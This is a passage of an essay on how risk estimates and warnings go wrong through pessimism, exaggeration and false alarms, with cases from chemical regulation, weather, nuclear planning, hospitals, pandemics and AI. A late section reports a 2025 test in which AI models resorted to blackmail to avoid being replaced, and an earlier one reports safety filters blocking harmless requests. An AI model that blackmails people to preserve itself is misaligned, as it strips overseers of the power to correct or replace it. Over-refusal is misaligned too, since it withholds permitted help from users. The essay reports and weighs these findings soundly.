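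Assuming outright that there is a threshold makes the opposite of the old mistake, because it understates the risk. If assessors think there is a 90% chance of a threshold and a 10% chance that the straight line is right, the expected risk from a small dose is a tenth of the straight-line figure, not zero. The earlier formaldehyde estimate also had the kind of omission that worried Finkel. The EPA put the average risk from outdoor air at 20 times its goal of one in a million, but left out a blood cancer because its scientists disagreed about how certain the link to formaldehyde was. Including it would have raised the figure to 77 times the goal.

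Other changes are easier to defend in principle. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would let assessors consider workers' protective equipment. Considering it would make estimates more accurate if assessors found out how often workers wear it, but less accurate if they assumed that all workers always do.

Some of the changes affect precautions rather than risk estimates. NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a brief by an environmental group that strongly opposes the administration, describes a proposal by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop requiring that radiation exposure be as low as reasonably achievable. The commission acknowledged that it couldn't refute the evidence that no dose is completely safe. Such a requirement makes nuclear plants reduce a risk without exaggerating it, so complaints about inflated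 estimates are no reason to remove it.

The EPA's latest data on toxic air pollution left out cancer risks for the first time in nearly 25 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026). Finkel noticed in 1989 that every revision the EPA had proposed lowered a risk estimate. An agency that was only trying to remove errors would probably find some estimates that were too low, and would publish more about its uncertainty instead of less.

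### Accounting, software and rain

Accountants also have a tradition of pessimism, which is to record a likely loss at once but wait to record a gain until it is nearly certain. Suppose a shop buys stock for 100, fears that it will fetch only 70, and records a loss of 30. If the stock sells for 100 the next year, the shop reports a profit of 30 that it never made. The first year's results look worse than they were and the next year's look better, so a manager could use this pessimism to hide a bad year. The International Accounting Standards Board dropped prudence from its general framework in 2010. When it restored the term in 2018, it defined prudence as caution under uncertainty and ruled out deliberately understating assets or income. Accountants at least find out what the stock sold for, whereas cancer assessors rarely learn how many people a chemical harmed.

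Software engineers sometimes need a safety figure for a program that has never failed, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In a method called conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can justify, and then calculate the worst result consistent with it. Suppose they are 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, it fails exactly that often if they are right and every time if they are wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

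0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1

or about 1.1%. If the program passes 100 realistic tests, the limit falls to about 0.104%, because a program that always fails would have failed the tests. The worst remaining possibility is one that fails about 1% of the time. The assumed worst case changes with the evidence, so it can't be a belief that anyone held from the start. The method produces a clearly labelled limit, which is useful for deciding whether to switch the program on. But engineers who multiplied several such limits together as though they were estimates would have the EPA's compounding problem.

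Rain forecasts can be pessimistic without being labelled that way. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked 14 months of forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, for 42 places. Its near-term forecasts were accurate when it gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but overall it predicted rain too often, especially in the warmer months. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver writes that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He attributes this to viewers blaming the forecaster for a ruined picnic but enjoying unexpected sunshine.

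The channel may have chosen the best figure for its own reputation, but its viewers face different losses from a wrong forecast. If a house painter can pay 10 to protect work worth 100 from rain, she will do so when she hears that the chance of rain is 20%, even if the true chance is 5% and her expected loss without protection is only 5.

### The missile gap

Unlike a chemical, an enemy can become more dangerous because its opponents overestimate the threat. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, some American officials predicted that it would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with better evidence from spy satellites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it continued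 a build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Robert McNamara, defense secretary during the American nuclear build-up of the 1960s, explained the reasons for it in a 1967 speech. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and McNamara thought a military planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case. He admitted that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also warned that each side's build-up provoked the other's.

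That reaction makes worst-case planning risky between rivals. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each wants only to match the other but overestimates the other's force by half. One builds up to 150, the other responds with 225, and the first then needs about 338. With accurate estimates, both would have stayed at 100. The Soviet Union did overtake the United States in long-range missiles by about 1970, though historians disagree about how much of its build-up was a response to the American one.

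McNamara was describing caution in planning, but the public and many of the politicians who voted for the money believed the gap was real. Planners who keep their estimates accurate can at least count the rival's reaction as a drawback of building more.

### Safeguards without a verdict

Some AI companies have recently taken precautions without having determined whether their models were dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI took a similar step for ChatGPT agent in July and for GPT-5 in August, saying it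 had no definitive evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic applied the same level of protection to its later flagship models that year. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, and by September the company reported that it had halved the rate of these errors since May. It could do this without changing its assessment of the danger, because it had never based the filters on a claim that the model was dangerous.

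This is the kind of caution Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended to regulators, but it is missing an important part, an estimate of the probability. "We can't rule it out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Either might justify a filter, but a government deciding how much to spend on defences against biological weapons needs to know which.

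## False alarms, alarm fatigue and lost credibility

A warning protects people only if they act on it. Officials can catch more dangers by sounding alarms on weaker evidence, but they will also raise more false alarms. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings after many have proved false. If it is severe enough, sounding alarms on weaker evidence can leave people less safe.

### How a more sensitive alarm can protect fewer people

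Suppose a town watches a river on 10,000 stormy days, and it floods on 1% of them. The town can choose between two alarms:

| | Strict alarm | Sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of floods that set it off | 90% | 99% |
| Share of other days that set it off | 5% | 20% |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 99 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 15% | Under 5% |
| Residents who respond (assumed) | 80% | 50% |
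| Residents protected in an average flood | 72% | About 50% |

The sensitive alarm misses only one flood in a hundred but protects fewer people than the strict alarm. It is also more disruptive, because an average resident leaves home about 1,040 times, compared with about 470 times with the strict alarm.

This result depends on invented response rates. The sensitive alarm does better if at least 73% of residents respond to it, so which alarm is better depends on how much false alarms actually reduce the response.

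Residents who ignore the sensitive alarm may be acting rationally. If leaving home is a tenth as bad as being caught in a flood, residents should leave only when the chance of a flood is above 10%. They should then leave when the strict alarm sounds, because the chance is above 10%, and stay when the sensitive one sounds, because it is below. Officials who exaggerate the chance of a flood, but keep sounding the alarm at the same stated probability, are in effect switching from the strict alarm to a more sensitive one.

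### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments on false alarms, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would get an electric shock, then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear, probably because they had little to go on except the experimenter's record. In one version, volunteers could protect themselves during a three-minute series of warnings, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

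LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested advice about icy roads. Students decided on each of 60 simulated nights whether to spend $1,000 on salting a town's roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The threshold probability was therefore 20%. A computer advised some students to salt at a 10% chance of freezing, and others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the results for the 354 students in the analysis:

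| Computer advised salting from | False alarms as a share of its warnings | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means students agreed with the advice no more often than students who never saw it. Students followed the most alarmist computer less than the ones that advised salting from a 20% or 30% chance of freezing, and they made worse decisions with it. But they also ignored the least alarmist one, perhaps because it missed so many freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference. The experiment covered a fairly narrow range of false-alarm rates, well below the 85% and 95% in the flood example.

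Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than cutting false alarms. Among those with the 20% computer, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991. A student who knows that the chance of freezing is 25% has no reason to feel deceived when it doesn't freeze.

Stating the probability can also backfire. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who knew the probability salted less often than students who saw only the expected temperature, apparently because they thought 20% was too low to act on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn honestly about unlikely catastrophes. LeClerc suggests comparing the odds with normal, for instance by saying that a 10% chance of extreme cold is 3.5 times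 the usual odds for a winter night, but he acknowledges that such comparisons can make people too cautious. Giving the probability along with the reason for acting on it seems safer.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal.

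Casualties are only indirect evidence of whether people heeded the warnings. Black and Ashley, in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, note that the mid-South has more tornado warnings than reported tornadoes, possibly because darkness, hills and forests hide some tornadoes. Night-time tornadoes are also especially deadly. Some places may therefore have both more apparent false alarms and more deaths for reasons unrelated to trust, although Simmons and Sutter did adjust for other influences on casualties.

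In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had actually done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take any protective action, and especially less likely to take shelter. Yet they didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, about 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is unclear how people could react to a rate they don't seem to perceive.

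The size of this effect gives a rough test of the flood example. Each extra percentage point in the false alarm ratio multiplied the odds of taking some protective action by about 0.98. Switching from the strict alarm to the sensitive one raises the ratio from 85% to 95%, which would reduce an 80% response to about 76%. The sensitive alarm would then protect about 76% of residents, compared with 72% for the strict one. The estimated effect on taking shelter is larger and would reduce the response to about 70%, making the strict alarm slightly better. Tornado results are weak evidence about floods, but they suggest that the assumed fall to 50% is much too steep and that the choice between the alarms is close. Simmons and Sutter similarly concluded that forecasters probably couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false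 alarms.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that a county's false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people had acted on warnings. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. But the average ratio was about 87%, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so little variation between counties, the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect.

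### Repeated hurricane evacuations

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to evacuate the coast before Hurricane Bertha, and again before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) reports that 42% of the residents interviewed evacuated before Bertha and 60% before Fran, the stronger storm. Only a few of those who planned to stay next time blamed earlier false alarms.

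Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, followed 123 people in one county through six storms, none of which hit the county directly:

| Storm | Maximum wind (mph) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha, 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran, 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie, 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis, 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd, 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene, 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Many of these people still left for Hurricane Floyd, which suggests that false alarms had not worn them out. They seem to have judged each storm by its strength. People who kept answering surveys about hurricanes may have been unusually cautious, but in a separate phone survey, 62% of people from the same county said they had left for Floyd.

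Officials did lose influence. In 1996 only 6% to 8% of residents considered the governor's office their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for The Weather Channel. Less than 2% of those undecided about leaving next time said their decision would depend on official orders. Residents did not need to trust the governor because they could watch the storm's track on television.

### Hospital alarms

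*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites an average of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, over 80% of which need no medical response. If each alarm took a minute to check, one patient would need almost 14 hours of checking a day, so nurses have to ignore some alarms even if they trust the monitors.

Estimates of how many clinical alarms are false vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86% to 99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that found only 15.3%. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. When a monitor correctly detects a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds, the alarm is accurate but not useful, and studies may differ on whether to count it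 as false.

Nurses sometimes ignore alarms or switch them off, and American regulators have attributed some deaths to alarm fatigue. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, but that figure doesn't show how many were caused by fatigue. The best evidence that nurses' responses weaken comes from a 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, who filmed nurses in a children's hospital. The nurses took longer to respond when there had been more useless alarms in the previous two hours, though busy shifts might explain some of the delay.

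Security guards can become used to false alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. They set off an alarm, but guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month.

### Why the results differ

People keep responding to warnings when they can check the danger for themselves. Coastal residents could follow a hurricane for days, but Breznitz's volunteers had to rely on what he told them. A nurse can check on a patient when an alarm sounds, but can't do so hundreds of times a day.

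How much a false alarm should reduce trust also depends on how often people expect the alarm to be wrong. Suppose that a good tornado service gives false warnings 70% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time. Another false warning then multiplies the odds that the service is poor by only 1.14, so it should hardly affect anyone's trust. But if a working dam siren is wrong 10% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time, each false alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, the siren has sounded falsely many times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought this was probably the wrong decision.

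Explaining a false alarm can help, because people may then see it as a reasonable precaution rather than a sign of incompetence. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open about what happened. The explanation has to be true, and a town whose siren keeps failing also needs to replace it.

### When people expect exaggeration

An exaggerated warning misstates the evidence, unlike an honest false alarm, which comes from uncertainty. People who learn to expect exaggeration may discount accurate warnings too. Suppose half of safety offices report the risk they estimate, half report four times that, and the public can't tell which is which. A reported risk of 1.6% could mean 1.6% from an honest office or 0.4% from an exaggerating one. If both kinds are equally likely to report that number, the public should read it as 1%. If the threshold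 for action is 1.2%, the public will ignore an honest warning that it should have heeded.

To be believed, the honest office would have to report about 2.6%. But if honest offices start exaggerating in this way, the public will eventually discount their reports further, and each office will need to exaggerate more to get the same response. Meanwhile, people who haven't learned to discount the reports will become far too frightened.

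In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased speaker can still communicate. In a version of their standard example, a danger could have any probability from 0% to 100%, all equally likely in advance. Residents want their level of precaution to match the probability, and the official wants it to be 10 points higher. Everyone knows they differ. Residents can't trust an exact figure, because the official would always inflate it. The official can credibly tell them only whether the probability is above or below 30%.

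Residents choose a precaution level of 15 after the lower message and 65 after the higher one, the averages of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 30%, the official wants a level of 40, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to lie. But residents will take the same precautions when the danger is 95% as when it is 35%. On average they are no more cautious than they would be with an honest official, and they lose most of the information.

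Real audiences are less sophisticated, but they do suspect exaggeration. In Dow and Cutter's mail survey, 27% of respondents thought the governor overstated hurricane risks, and 37% thought national television did. Most of them still evacuated for Hurricane Floyd. Distrust is probably more dangerous when an official is the only source of information.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Some experts privately put the chance of a new pandemic as low as 2%. Yet the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

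More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. In December the government suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome in about one in 100,000 people. The syndrome is a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill.

Officials could have justified making a vaccine without exaggerating, since a 2% chance of a million deaths is an expected 20,000 deaths. Committing in advance to use it was harder to justify. One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested stockpiling the vaccine and waiting to see whether the virus spread. If officials had openly put the risk at 2%, this option would have been more attractive, because everyone would have known that the vaccine would probably not be needed. In their 1978 review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it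 to people as a single decision.

The episode embarrassed public health officials, but it is poor evidence of how false alarms alone affect trust, because the vaccine had also hurt people. That would have damaged trust even if the pandemic had arrived.

### Swine flu in 2009

The 2009 swine flu pandemic was real but milder than many people feared. The World Health Organization declared it in June, and in July Britain's chief medical officer published a worst-case planning figure of 65,000 deaths. Britain recorded 457. Officials used the larger figure to plan hospital care, but many people understood it as a forecast. An official review in 2010 found the government's response proportionate. Researchers later estimated that about 284,000 people had died worldwide in the first year.

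France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about 8% of its population. In national surveys, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, then fell to about 25% by 2016. The timing suggests that the campaign damaged trust, but people had other reasons for distrust, including worries about the vaccine's safety and the government's decision to rely on special vaccination centres instead of family doctors.

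The French government may also have become less cautious after the false alarm of 2009. France had about a billion surgical masks in store around the time of that pandemic, but only about 117 million when Covid-19 arrived. Critics had accused the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, of wasting money in 2009, and some people think the stockpile shrank because officials feared similar criticism. A tighter budget and a new policy of making employers buy masks for their own staff also contributed.

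### Understatement in climate science

Fear of crying wolf can also make experts too reassuring. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, describes how emergency agencies may play down a possible disaster or delay a warning because they worry that people will tire of the message. This definitely reduces protection, while the fatigue it avoids may be small.

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to understate dramatic changes, and called this habit "erring on the side of least drama". Arctic sea ice, for instance, had shrunk faster than most models predicted. Brysse and colleagues thought this happens because scientists value restraint, don't want to look emotional, and become even more careful when critics accuse them of alarmism.

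Their clearest example is sea level. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The panel acknowledged the omission and said the rise could be greater, but many readers probably remembered only the range. By 2013 the panel could include more of this effect, and it projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres. Leaving a process out of a projection amounts to assuming it will add nothing, which was unlikely here.

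Brysse and colleagues chose cases that illustrate their argument, so those cases don't show that climate scientists understate everything. Most published projections of average global temperature have been fairly accurate. The panel also made an embarrassing overstatement in 2007, when it said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

Scientists should not correct for understatement by inflating every forecast, since planners may add their own safety margins. A city planning a sea wall needs the central projection, the range, and a rough estimate of whatever the models leave out. If scientists omit that estimate to avoid sounding alarmist, the city may build the wall too low.

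### Have warnings about AI been right?

Warnings are much easier to judge in hindsight. Mazur, a sociologist, assessed health scares, including those about nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills, 30 to 50 years later, but most warnings about AI are only a few years old. Warnings about AI's capabilities are the easiest to check, and they have held up well. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

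Some forecasts have been too early. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later this wasn't true of the software industry as a whole, though Amodei said it was true of many teams at Anthropic.

A correct forecast of AI's capabilities doesn't confirm a forecast of harm. In the same tournament, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the top forecasters put it at about 0.4%. The Olympiad result shows that both groups underestimated AI's mathematical ability, but it doesn't show whose extinction estimate is more accurate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of many AI fears, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's abilities can advance quickly while businesses and governments take decades to adopt the technology, which leaves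 time to respond to harms.

Warnings about harm have a mixed record:

- **Text generation:** In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.
- **Elections:** Many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the elections of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Fakes didn't have the dramatic effect that people had feared, although stronger models could still make them more dangerous.
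- **Hacking:** In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more harmful within two years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.
- **Jobs:** In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period hasn't ended, and economists disagree about how much AI has affected young workers so far.
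- **Disobedient AI:** Theorists had long predicted that AI systems might resist being shut down. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies in a fictional office, where many of them resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised studies of this kind that year for relying on anecdotes and lacking proper controls. A contrived test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would try it in ordinary use.

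OpenAI said it was unsure about the danger when it warned about GPT-2, and waiting nine months to release the full model did little harm. The warning is still often used as an example of crying wolf. Warnings of extinction can't have a record of confirmed successes.

### Have AI warnings cost their authors credibility?

Some influential people distrust the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it. When Anthropic reported the Chinese hacking campaign a month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that companies were using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating freely available models out of existence. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Sacks was defending the administration's policy and Meta released such models. But Anthropic also stands to gain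 from some rules, and a company that warns about its own product may be advertising how powerful it is. LeCun's accusation shows how an audience that expects exaggeration can dismiss a specific report of something that has already happened, without any evidence that the report is false.

Amodei himself has blamed exaggeration for some of this distrust. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he argued that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. He said they had used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, which made a backlash inevitable. In his view, politicians then lost interest in the risks just as the real danger was increasing. His explanation is plausible, but politicians also had other reasons to change their minds, such as competition with China and heavy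 investment in AI.

The general public shows little sign of fatigue. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. In experiments with over 10,000 people, published the same year, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Neither result measures trust in the people giving the warnings, and the experiments can't show how people would react to years of such headlines, because participants read only a few, once.

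The British hacking forecast is a good model for AI warnings because it gave a period and a level of confidence, so the forecasters could gain or lose credibility depending on whether they were right. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no probability or date, so no event short of extinction can settle whether they were right. People have to judge it by how much they already trust the signatories.
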